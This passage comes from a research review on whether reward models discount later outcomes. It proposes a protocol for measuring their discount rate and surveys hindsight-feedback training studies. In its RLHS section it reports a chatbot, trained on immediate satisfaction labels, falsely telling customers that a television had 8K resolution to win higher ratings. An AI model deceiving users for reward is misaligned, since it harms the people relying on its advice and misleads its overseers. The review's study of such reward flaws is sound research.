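Response length could distort an estimate of discounting in either direction. Advice about later outcomes often explains several steps and conditions, so a reward model that favours long answers might appear patient. But if the longer response fully solved an immediate problem, the same reward model would appear impatient.

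Tone is harder to separate from time preference. Anderson and colleagues argue that single-session labels reward agreement and validation to the detriment of the user's longer-term interests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which used an AI judge's prediction of user satisfaction as the reward, provides some evidence. Cautious phrases lowered the reward in every setting, and referring the user to a professional lowered it in the two settings that involved advice.

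Seeing a therapist takes effort now and may help later, so a penalty for referrals could reflect neglect of later benefits. But asking the user questions raised the reward in the same two settings, and answering a question also takes effort before it brings any benefit. The judge may instead have predicted that users like attention and dislike being sent elsewhere. These results also cover only the responses that the trained models wrote, so they may not hold for matched advice.

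### Reading a reward model's internal activity

Researchers can also train probes on a reward model's internal activity, as they did with Qwen3-4B. In *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), Huo, Wang and colleagues froze each reward model and trained probes on its activity at the end of a response. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers six features, none of which concerns time: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

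On the easier version, which has two labels per feature, the best reward model averaged 79.6% accuracy, and an ordinary Llama chat model of the same size reached 75.2%. Ordinary language models usually scored 1 to 10 percentage points below related reward models, which suggests that much of the information was already in the models before preference training.

High accuracy on a single feature can be misleading. Probes of five reward models from different developers or families all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, a result a probe would get by always choosing the more common label. Preference training may also make some information harder to detect. Probes of the reward model UltraRM-13B were only 54.5% accurate on harmlessness, compared with 78.1% for a Llama chat model of the same size. A probe that can detect delays in a language model might therefore fail on a reward model built from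 it.

Even a successful probe would show only that a reward model represents delay, not that delay affects the score it gives. The probe that Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained on Qwen3-4B was most accurate at layer 26, but steering changed the model's choices most at layers 19 to 22.

### Direct evidence on discounting

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a discount curve to a reward model's scores, or tested whether a benefit scores lower when its stated date is later. Knox and colleagues wrote in 2022 that research on learning rewards from human preferences lacked a rigorous treatment of discounting. Researchers have since fitted discount curves to policies' choices, but existing probes of reward models don't vary an outcome's delay while keeping its size and likelihood fixed. It is therefore unknown whether reward models discount, how steeply they might do so,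 or whether any discounting comes from the labels or the base model.

The nearest evidence comes from Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They trained reward models on artificial labels that mostly favoured answers showing one of 29 cognitive biases, including hyperbolic discounting. For each question, three labels favoured the biased answer and one favoured the unbiased answer. The language model Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before it was trained on the resulting reward model's scores, and 1.8% of the time afterwards.

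The formula from the first section helps explain why a three-to-one majority had such a large effect. For that majority, the formula gives a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1. With the experiment's penalty weight of 0.04, exact optimisation would multiply the odds of the biased answer by about e^27.

Horter and colleagues then reduced the influence of suspect labels. A language model estimated the probability D that each chosen answer was biased, and the training loss multiplied the score gap by

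weight = σ(30 × (0.40 − D)).

A label with D = 0.2 keeps almost its full weight, while one with D = 0.6 has a weight of about 0.0025. With this correction, the policy gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time. The method depends on the judge recognising the bias. Compared with standard training, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%.

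The experiment shows that systematic bias in labels can pass through a reward model into a policy. But the overall figures combine all 29 biases, so they don't measure how much of the discounting passed through. The discounting questions, taken from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), test for preference reversals rather than how steeply a model discounts, so a model that always chose the earlier sum would pass however steep its discounting was.

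Three benchmarks for reward models cover long text or multiple sessions, but none measures how a score changes when the same benefit arrives later. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests judgements of long responses, and *LongRM* (2025) tests judgements that depend on long documents or conversations. *PRMB* (2026) is the most relevant of the three because it covers counselling over multiple sessions, where advice in one session can affect the next.

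*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests language models with prompts in which users ask for help choosing between something enjoyable now and something clearly better in the long term. A judge rates each reply from 0, for clearly recommending the long-term option, to 100, for enthusiastically recommending the immediate one. Researchers could start by giving both kinds of reply to a reward model and seeing which scores higher. Without stated amounts and dates, the result would indicate the direction of a time preference but not a discount rate.

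## A protocol for measuring a reward model's discount rate

Nobody appears to have measured a reward model's discount rate, but most of the tools for doing so already exist. Economists know how to find indifference points, and researchers who test language models know how to check whether an answer depends on the amounts of money or on the layout of the question. The protocol proposed here combines these methods. Its scores and ties for reward models are invented.

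### Treating scores as utilities

An economist who watches someone choose between two investments has to infer how much better the chosen one seemed. A language model that must answer "A" or "B" first computes a score, called a logit, for each letter. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly in seven open models and treated them as utilities. For five proprietary models, whose logits aren't fully available, they estimated the same quantities mainly from repeated answers.

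They assume that an option's score is κV + ζ. V is the option's value, κ converts value into score units, and ζ is a shift shared by all the options in a prompt, which disappears when one score is subtracted from another. For investments they set

V = μ − wR, with R = σ² + μ²,

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation and w is the weight on risk. An investment with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% has R = 1,000, and one with 6% and 10% has R = 136. The two are equally good at w = 4/864, or about 0.0046. Qwen3-8B had a w of 0.0031, which favours the riskier investment, and Ministral 3 had 0.0114, which favours the safer one. All twelve models had a positive w, so all were averse to risk.

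Buchanan and Foster estimated w by regressing the score gap on the differences in μ and R. The slopes are κ and −κw, so their ratio gives w whatever the value of κ.

They also presented every pair in both orders. Suppose the gap (A minus B) is 1.5 when the risky investment is listed as A, and −0.5 when the safe one is. Half the difference between the two gaps, 1.0, is the risky investment's lead, and half their sum, 0.5, is the bonus for being listed as A. In the open models, the choice never depended on position when one investment was better on both return and risk. It depended on position in 14% of cases when higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% when the two investments had equal estimated utility. Position therefore matters most for the closely matched pairs that a protocol based on finding ties relies on.

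The estimates also depended on wording, more in some models than in others. Across three phrasings of the same task, Qwen3-8B's w stayed between 0.0031 and 0.0036, while Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0091.

Buchanan and Foster note that their method covers only investments and only answers given without reasoning. The second limit matters less for an ordinary reward model, which produces its score in a single pass. Unlike a language model's logit, which reflects the model's own tendency to choose an option, a reward score reflects how highly the model rates a piece of advice. The protocol would therefore measure the discount rate implied by the advice that the reward model favours.

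### Finding a tie

The user in each prompt has two offers. Take pays $100 today, and Wait pays a sum X after a delay. The two responses are identical except that one recommends Take and the other recommends Wait. The experimenter scores both responses and raises X until the scores are equal. If Wait scores 0.1 below Take at $105 and 0.1 above it at $115, the scores are equal at about $110.

Any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves the tie in the same place. This is useful because the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores may have no fixed meaning. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used to pick the best response only has to rank responses correctly.

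The "Wait" and "Take" responses must answer the same prompt, because scores under different prompts share no common scale. Only the gap between the two scores within a prompt can measure discounting. Score differences between prompts still carry some information about helpfulness. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score, which made six reward models worse at picking helpful responses from a pool covering many prompts.

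The grid that Mráz and Shenk used on Qwen3-32B would suit a reward model too. It combines eight ratios between the two sums, twelve delays and eight immediate payments from $30 to $800, for a total of 768 prompts. Delays are in days where possible, because "in a year" may carry associations that "in 365 days" does not. Their results also show two problems to plan for. Where the steered model never chose to wait, they could say only that the tie was at least 100 times the immediate sum. Some choices also flipped back and forth as the later sum rose, leaving more than one possible tie. Mráz and Shenk averaged over these flips, but for a reward model it would be better to report them, since they are evidence about whether a discount rate exists.

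The reward model also has to use the sums and dates in the prompt, which it may not do. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that cutting the question short barely changed the scores of worked solutions, but altering the numbers did change them. Some prompts should therefore have an obvious answer. If Wait pays $90 in a month, "Take" should score higher. If both offers pay today and Wait pays $200, "Wait" should score higher. A reward model that fails these checks might pass if both responses repeat the sums and dates. If it still fails, there is no point in fitting a curve.

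### From ties to a discount curve

Suppose $100 today ties with $110 in 1 month and with $150 in 12 months. If value is proportional to money, then D(1) = 100/110 = 0.909 and D(12) = 100/150 = 0.667.

A constant monthly factor fitted to the first tie predicts a weight of 0.909^12 = 0.319 at 12 months, less than half the measured weight. A hyperbolic curve through the first tie has k = 0.1 per month and predicts 1/2.2, or about 0.45, which is also too low. The present-bias form βδ^t fits both points. Dividing the 12-month weight by the 1-month weight gives δ^11 = 0.733, so δ is about 0.972 per month and β is about 0.935.

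This fit is weak evidence of present bias, because a form with two free parameters can pass through almost any two points. Measuring the tie at a third delay would test the form. At six months, the fitted form predicts a tie at $127.

But even a perfect fit at every delay would leave another explanation. Suppose the reward model discounts by a constant 0.972 per month and also scores the word "Wait" lower than "Take", by an amount that an extra $7 would offset. Its ties would again be at $110, $127 and $150, and no further delay would tell the two explanations apart. The protocol therefore needs a model of the score gap with a separate term for everything unrelated to value:

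r(wait) − r(now) = κ[D(t)v(X) − v(100)] + b.

Here v is the value of a sum of money, and b is any fixed bonus or penalty for the response that recommends waiting. The next table gives the ties each explanation predicts, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Explanation | $100 today and X today | $100 today and X in 1 month | $100 today and X in 12 months | $100 in 12 months and X in 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
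| Constant factor of 0.909 | $100 | $110 | $314 | $110 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 per month | $100 | $110 | $220 | $105 |
| Present bias, β = 0.935, δ = 0.972 | $100 | $110 | $150 | $103 |
| Constant factor of 0.972, $7 penalty on "Wait" | $107 | $110 | $150 | $113 |

The present-bias and wording explanations differ only in the first and last columns of ties, and both of those come from controls.

### What each control identifies

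| Control | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Both offers pay today | b, κ and the shape of v |
| Both offers move a year ahead | Whether D(t) has an extra drop at the start |
| The prompt guarantees both payments | The part of D(t) that comes from doubt about payment |
| Responses have equal length, and the offers swap order | The parts of b that come from length and position |
| Several phrasings | How much every estimate depends on wording |
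| Several base models, same labels | The part of D(t) that comes from the base model |

In this version of the prompt, both sums arrive at noon today, but the offers are still called Take and Wait. D is then 1, so at X = $100 the two values cancel and the gap equals b. If b is −0.14 and the gap rises by 0.02 with each extra dollar, then κ is 0.02 and Wait needs an extra $7 to tie. The ties for delayed payments can then be corrected by using $107 instead of $100, which makes D(1) 107/110, or 0.97, and D(12) 107/150, or 0.71.

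The slopes give a second estimate. If an extra dollar raises the gap by 0.02 when it arrives today and by 0.0143 when it arrives in 12 months, then D(12) is 0.0143/0.02, again about 0.71. This estimate doesn't depend on b, but it requires κ to be the same in every prompt, whereas the estimate from a tie requires only that the scores put the options in the right order.

The same prompts show whether value is proportional to money. If the step from $100 to $200 raises the gap by more than the step from $200 to $300, v flattens as sums grow, and treating it as proportional makes the discount look steeper than it is. With a square-root curve and no penalty on "Wait", the tie at $150 would mean a D(12) of 0.82 instead of 0.67. The flattening could also come from the score scale, since training may not make equal gaps mean equal differences in value. It is safest to report the discount both with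 v proportional to money and with v flattening.

**Both payments move a year later.** Present bias affects them equally once neither is immediate, so the tie should fall from $110 to $103. The sums must stay the same, because an agent with a constant discount rate can still switch from waiting to collecting if the reward's percentage growth slows, as Tannira and Bettencourt show. For example, if a reward grows by a fixed amount each period and the discount rate is 5% per period, an agent without present bias waits until period 20 and then collects.

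A reward model might also score the earlier of two delayed payments as if it were immediate. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a language model to explain its choices between payments in one week and in four weeks, its answer described the earlier one as "the immediate reward". Repeating the comparison with both payments pushed back by a month, a year and five years would show whether the amounts at which they score equally stop changing once both dates are clearly in the future.

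The prompt should guarantee both payments, so that the measured discount reflects delay and not the risk of non-payment. Suppose the 12-month payment that ties with $100 today falls from $150 to $120 when the prompt says that both sums are already in a protected account. D(12) then rises from 0.67 to 0.83, which suggests that the reward model had been scoring the later payment as if it had a 20% chance of failing. If only one payment is called guaranteed, the word itself could raise that option's score. The prompt should also say that prices will not change and that the money can't earn interest, because otherwise even a perfectly patient adviser would prefer $100 today to $101 in a year.

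The statement about the certainty of payment belongs in the prompt, not in the responses. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers and found that the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. A response that recommends waiting "if you trust the payer" might score lower because of the hedge, and the lower score would look like impatience.

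One-sentence responses are easy to match in length, but advice normally comes with reasons, so a second set of responses should add reasons of equal length to both responses in each pair. A single correction for length would not work for every reward model, because their length biases differ. Fein and colleagues found that an older model favoured long correct answers, while several newer ones penalised length, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer. They reduced these biases by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones and removing it. The experimenter could measure the ties before and after such a correction. If the apparent discount shrinks, part of it came from length.

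A reward model scores one response at a time, but the prompt still has to list one offer first, so the order can affect the scores. Fein and colleagues found position bias in reward models too. Averaging the gap over both orders removes a fixed bonus for the offer listed first, as it did for the investments.

The protocol repeats the measurement with several phrasings, because small changes to the text can reverse a reward model's preference, as Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench*. Paraphrasing alone lowered the accuracy of a reward model they had trained by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of task. If five phrasings put the 12-month tie at $130, $140, $150, $165 and $190, D(12) ranges from 0.77 down to 0.53, and this range is more informative than the average. Scoring the same text again would add nothing, since an ordinary reward model returns essentially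 the same number each time.

Six delays, eight later sums, three immediate sums, two orders and five phrasings make 1,440 prompts, or 2,880 scores for each reward model.

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from different base models on identical labels, and the reward models kept some of their base models' values. Repeating that design with the Take and Wait prompts would show whether a discount rate can be inherited in the same way. The experimenter could also put the same offers to each base model and read its logits, as Buchanan and Foster did, then check whether the more impatient base model produces the more impatient reward model. Each reward model needs several training runs, because two runs might differ in their ties just because of retraining. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that retraining a small reward model changed the order of 15% to 19% of response pairs.

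### Testing the protocol on a known discount rate

Before anyone trusts the protocol on a real reward model, it should recover a known discount rate from a model deliberately trained to have it. Buchanan and Foster ran this kind of test for risk, training Llama 3.1 8B towards a value of 0.0001 for the parameter w and, separately, 0.0045. On investments outside the training set, their method estimated w at 0.000087 and 0.00456. Christian and colleagues similarly trained a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, then checked which of several measures identified those words.

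For discounting, simulated judges could label a set of money choices. One group might have β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99 per month, another might be perfectly patient, and a third might be patient but dislike the word "Wait". After training a reward model on each group's labels, the experimenter would run the protocol without knowing which group each model was trained on. For the third group, the protocol should find a negative b and no discounting. If it reports impatience, the controls aren't working.

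Success would show that the protocol can detect discounting in a reward model trained on clean labels about money. Real labels are noisier and mostly not about money, so a real reward model may not have a discount rate as well defined as the simulated ones.

### Advice without a common unit

Most advice doesn't involve two sums of money. In the assignment example, the finished answer brings relief tonight and the lesson may bring a better examination result, and the two can't be compared in dollars. A tie between them would show that the reward model assigns them equal value, but not how much the delay had reduced the lesson's value.

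The solution is to keep both responses fixed and change only the date of the benefit. The experimenter scores the lesson and the finished answer under three prompts. In one, the examination is tomorrow. In another, it is in three months. In the last, there is no examination and the student will never need the method again. If "gap" means the lesson's score minus the finished answer's, then

D(3 months) = [gap(3 months) − gap(no exam)] / [gap(tomorrow) − gap(no exam)].

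If the gaps are 0.8 for tomorrow, 0.4 for three months and −0.2 for no examination, subtracting the no-examination gap from the other two gives 1.0 for tomorrow and 0.6 for three months, so D(3 months) is 0.6/1.0, or 0.6. The unknown values of relief and learning cancel, and so does any fixed bonus for length or tone, because the responses are identical in all three prompts. The result is relative to tomorrow, so it would miss an extra drop in value between now and tomorrow.

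This calculation uses the sizes of the gaps, so κ must not change from one prompt to the next. To help check this, the experimenter could also score a polite and a rude version of the same reply, whose gap should not depend on the date of the examination. If that gap halves when the date moves, the change in the lesson's lead may have nothing to do with discounting.

The examination date can also matter for good reasons unrelated to discounting. A student with three months until the examination can take the finished answer tonight and learn the method next week, so even a patient judge might favour the lesson less than if the examination were tomorrow. The student may also forget the method before the examination. The prompt therefore has to say that tonight is the only chance to learn the method and that the student will remember it, though this makes the scenario less natural.

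Some cases do have a common unit. If an hour of learning tonight saves X hours of revision in three months, the experimenter can vary X and look for a tie, as with money. A tie at 1.5 hours would give a D of 0.67, provided that an hour of work is equally unpleasant on both dates.

The example pairs in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* would be a good starting point. In one, a user who has been sober for 47 days attends a recovery programme every morning at 7. A client offers promising freelance work but wants calls at 7:30 for the next two weeks. One reply advises turning the work down unless the client moves the calls, and the other advises taking it. The user describes both options neutrally, which matters because Fein and colleagues found that reward models still favour agreement with the user, and that removing a single direction did not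 fix this.

The long-term option is clearly better in all of these pairs, so a reward model could score well just by learning to favor restraint. The test set also needs cases where immediate relief is the right choice, such as a student who already knows the method and needs sleep. Topics could come from the four areas where Denton and colleagues see immediate value conflicting with later harm: cognitive capacity, relationships, emotional well-being, and agency and identity. Estimating the discount rate separately for each area would show whether the reward model discounts later outcomes in general or only on some topics, such as studying.

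All these prompts state the later benefit, but real ones often don't. A reward model could give full weight to an examination that the prompt mentions and none to one that is left unstated. Removing the sentence about the examination would test this. If the lesson's lead then falls from 0.8 to 0.1, that lead depends heavily on the prompt stating the benefit, and a low discount rate measured with the sentence included would be weak evidence about the reward model's effect in training.

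### Agent runs

A reward model for agents may score a whole run, including the commands and their results. Suppose an agent has to repair a billing program that no longer works with a supplier's software. In one run, it quickly patches the problem by going back to an old version of the supplier's software. In the other, it rewrites part of the program to work with the new version, which takes longer but prevents the next failure. Both runs end with the program working and its tests passing.

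The task description gives the date when the supplier will withdraw the old version and the patched program will fail. The experimenter scores the same two runs with that date set to tomorrow, to six months from now and to never. If the lasting fix's lead over the patch is 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1 respectively, the formula for advice gives D(6 months) = 0.4/1.0 = 0.4. The lasting fix takes more steps and leaves a longer record, but a fixed penalty for length cancels here too.

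As with the lesson, some reasons to prefer the patch have nothing to do with impatience. A company may sensibly patch the program now and rewrite it in the spring, or may plan to retire it. The task description should specify that the program will stay in use and that nobody will work on it again before the withdrawal date. It should also include the cost of the failure in hours of work, so that a later failure doesn't also seem smaller.

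Tone is a confound whenever an agent explains what it is doing. One of Mráz and Shenk's test pairs draws a similar contrast, between "containing the spreading damage" and "redesigning the architecture to prevent recurrence". A reward model that gives higher scores to text containing the word "architecture" would appear patient if the experimenter looked only at which run scored higher. The comparison across dates is less affected by this, but versions of both runs without the explanations would still help.

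The task description also needs several phrasings. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models that rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5, and finds that the same run can receive a failing score under one wording of the goal and a successful score under another. If rewording the billing task moves the gap by 0.5, a change of 0.6 between tomorrow and six months is weak evidence of discounting.

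### Results that would count against a stable discount rate

Fitting a curve always produces a discount rate, so the experimenter should decide in advance which results would make that rate meaningless. The simplest case is when the gap does not rise with the later sum or fall with the delay. The rate would also be meaningless if the ties vary more between phrasings than between delays. For example, if the one-month tie ranges from $104 to $160 across phrasings and the 12-month tie from $115 to $190, the wording affects the tie more than eleven extra months of delay does.

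Ties should also be transitive. If $100 today ties with $127 in six months and with $150 in 12 months, then $127 in six months should tie with $150 in 12 months, once the experimenter has corrected for b. This holds for any discount function, including a hyperbolic or present-biased one. People often fail such tests, demanding a larger total return when a delay is split into parts. No D(t) could describe a reward model that failed in the same way, though the model might have learned something real about human judgement.

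The estimates of D(12) from the ties and from the slopes should also agree. A large difference between them would mean that the equation for the score gap is wrong. They may disagree, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that language models' time preferences were unstable across contexts.

Finally, the fitted curve should predict score gaps that the experimenter did not use to fit it. Buchanan and Foster's formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' score gaps on investments chosen to make the estimates precise, but only 48% to 71% on pairs drawn at random, even though the estimates of w hardly changed. A discount rate could likewise be easy to reproduce and still leave much of a reward model's scoring unexplained.

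Some other results would be compatible with a stable rate. A hyperbolic curve can be stable, and a tie that moves when the prompt guarantees payment may show only that the reward model's scores depend on risk. Different rates for money, health and study would rule out a single rate, but each could still be stable within its domain.

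## Training experiments that compare immediate with later feedback

A judge who labels advice right after reading it has to guess how it will turn out. Several training experiments replace the guess with an outcome, usually a simulated one, and compare the resulting policy with one trained on immediate labels. These experiments mostly measure what the policy does, so they give only indirect evidence about a reward model's scores.

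### Shopping advice judged before and after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built three settings in which a chatbot advises a customer: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. The customer has three options and one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the options' features, and the listings leave some of these unspecified.

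The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and acted as the judge. It compared the service at two stores, either right after the conversations or after being told whether the purchases met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 preference pairs for each setting, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.

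They also defined a "true utility" that ignores how the customer feels. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one test conversation, the customer required 8K resolution, which the televisions at $1,438 and $1,860 had. Buying the first scores 1, and buying the second scores 1438/1860, or 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate labels claimed that a $1,010 set also had 8K resolution, although its listing didn't specify the resolution. The customer bought that set. The chatbot trained on later labels recommended the $1,438 set.

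In all three settings, training on immediate labels raised satisfaction while true utility fell. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to between −1 and 1.

| Training algorithm | When the judge gave the label | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
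| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

PPO trains the policy on a reward model's scores, while DPO trains it directly on the preference pairs. The damage appeared with both methods, so it does not require a separate reward model, but it was worse with PPO. Customers would have done better buying nothing than following either chatbot trained on immediate labels.

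A study with 200 people gave similar results. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots about the products, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers then chose to keep or return the product, and the study used these decisions to calculate the regret rate.

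| Labels used in training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Participants rated the chatbots almost equally before the outcome, so a company relying on a thumbs-up button at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The participants were real people, but the requirements were not their own and the purchases were hypothetical.

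Using a language model as the judge could also have distorted the training labels. To check this, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same store as Llama-3.1-70B in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement with the majority could still plausibly be as low as about 74%. Agreement might also be lower for advice with no explicit requirement to meet.

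### Why immediate labels favoured false claims

An immediate label depends on the customer's forecast, which the chatbot can influence. In another test conversation, none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing and expects a utility of 0. If it claims that one does, the customer expects a utility of up to 1 but gets −1. A judge who relies on the customer's expectation rates the false claim up to 1 higher than the truth, while a judge who knows the outcome rates it 1 lower.

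With hindsight feedback, a simulation determines the outcome without treating the chatbot's claims as evidence about the product. A false claim can still change what the customer buys, but it can't make an unsuitable television look suitable afterwards. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't need to be very accurate because the chatbot can't gain by distorting the simulation. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own model, utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

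This result is reassuring about occasional errors, but a consistent error could still bias the policy. In the assignment example, a simulator that always overestimated how much students remember would make the lesson seem more useful than it is, so training would favour lessons even for students who gain nothing from them.

Hindsight feedback also reflects only the outcomes that the judge learns about. In one failure, dishwashers at $770 and $950 both had the adjustable racks that the customer required, but the chatbot trained on later labels mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, which gives a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. Feedback that the purchase met the requirement would not reveal that the customer could have spent $180 less.

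### Whether the experiment could detect impatience

Customers in the shopping experiment appeared to discount later outcomes, but impatience is not needed to explain this. A perfectly patient customer who believes a false claim gives the same label as an impatient one, and true utility does not depend on when the television arrives. A researcher who saw only the immediate labels would find that later outcomes had little influence on them, and might wrongly conclude that the customer discounted steeply.

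Results on other tasks also suggest that the training changed the chatbot's honesty more than its attitude to time. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on hallucination tests, which check for invented or false statements and involve no delayed outcomes. Average accuracy was 0.44 before preference training, 0.43 after training on immediate shopping labels and 0.50 after training on later ones.

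However, the experiment never varied the length of the delay, so it could not measure a judge's impatience. The judge also gives the later label after learning the outcome. Because the outcome is no longer in the future, even an impatient judge may give it full weight. The table shows the weights that two invented judges, who give identical immediate labels, put on the later outcome.

| Judge | Immediate label | Immediate label, with the true outcome and its date stated | Label after the outcome |
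|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, but foresees only 45% of the benefit | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Foresees everything, but discounts it to 45% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |

Liang and colleagues compared the kinds of labels in the first and last columns, but only the middle column distinguishes these judges. There, the judge still labels the advice on the day it is given, but the prompt truthfully states what will happen and when, so an experimenter can vary the date as in the protocol.

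The last column would be different if judges kept the weight they had given the outcome in advance, as in the earlier example of labellers who learn an examination result. *RLHS* makes the same assumption in its theoretical part, where the reward at step t has a weight of γ^t. It shows that if rewards vary by at most 1 per step, ignoring everything after N steps changes the comparison between two outcomes by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). Bringing this error below 1 takes 21 steps of hindsight at γ = 0.9 and 458 at γ = 0.99. The developer therefore has to wait longer for a label from a more patient judge, and even an error-free label would reproduce the judge's own discounting.

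### Labelling a question by the next turn

An earlier experiment applied hindsight to a single exchange. A question about "football" can refer to more than one sport, so an assistant may do better to ask which one the user means. But a labeller who sees only the assistant's first reply may prefer a complete answer, even one based on a guess. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) therefore had simulated users reply to each clarifying question, and based the label on whether the assistant's next answer was the one each user wanted.

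Three small models were trained with DPO on these labels, and copies of them were trained on labels from Starling, a reward model fitted to 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The models were scored on F1, which combines the share of expected answers that a model gives with the share of its answers that are expected.

| Model | Before preference training | Starling's labels | Next-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|
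| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The next-turn labels did better than Starling's by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Starling, an actual reward model, was worse at picking out the questions that would lead to useful answers. This does not show that Starling prefers answering immediately over asking a clarifying question, because both sets of labels compared only clarifying questions with each other.

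In a second version, the models could also answer directly, and ties between a question and an answer went to the answer. Llama 2 then asked a question 56% of the time. By the paper's main measure, its choice between asking and answering was right in 61.9% of cases, compared with 55.4% for random choices with the same share of questions. Its F1 was 24.3, below the 32.8 it achieved by always asking, but F1 includes no penalty for the extra turn a question requires from the user.

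### Rewards that look several turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this approach to several turns. For each possible response, they simulated how the conversation might continue for up to w further turns, then averaged

task success + engagement − a penalty for length

over the simulated conversations. A language model judged the engagement.

Suppose a direct answer has a 50% chance of being what the user wants, while asking a question first incurs a penalty of 0.1 but raises the chance to 90%. Ignoring engagement, the direct answer scores 0.5 and the question scores −0.1 when w = 0. When w = 1, the question scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is higher than the direct answer's score. The window acts as a discount function that gives full weight to the next w turns and none to later ones.

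In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One response writes the code at once but makes several wrong assumptions, and the other first asks about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but rewards that took the next two or three turns into account were much higher for the questions.

The best evidence that the horizon itself matters comes from a document-editing task. Wu and colleagues trained models with window sizes of w = 0, 1, 2 and 3, using the same three reward components. Every model with w above 0 did better than the one with w = 0, and longer windows generally helped. In a separate study with 201 people, the full method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original Llama model. That study had no comparison model trained on immediate rewards, so it does not show how much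 of the improvement came from the longer horizon.

The training conversations also used simulated users, played by a language model. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters by changing only the simulator during training. Training with a role-played user raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But real people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 58.1% of the time.

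A rise in simulated long-term reward is therefore weak evidence that people will benefit. But role-played users can work. *CollabLLM* used one, and its assistant did well with real people on similar writing tasks.

More recent methods differ in how they turn a conversation into a reward. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) derives a reward for each turn from the final outcome, and tests this on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations. *MIMESIS* (2026) adds coaching notes on individual replies, based on a simulated user's thoughts and reactions. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulated user rate every turn and uses the average rating as the reward, which worked better than an external judge. This average covers the whole conversation but includes no hindsight, because each rating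 reflects how satisfied the user is at that moment.

Language models also seem to find whole conversations harder to judge than single turns. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgements of both for conversations with text and images. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. A longer horizon may therefore add errors to the labels even if it reduces errors of another kind.

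### The cost of an unnecessary question

An assistant trained to look ahead can ask for clarification too often. On questions not used in training, Wu and colleagues' assistant asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model, and in 28% of unambiguous cases, up from 10%. In the example where asking carries a penalty of 0.1, a question is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points, so an assistant that is already 95% sure what the user wants should answer without asking.

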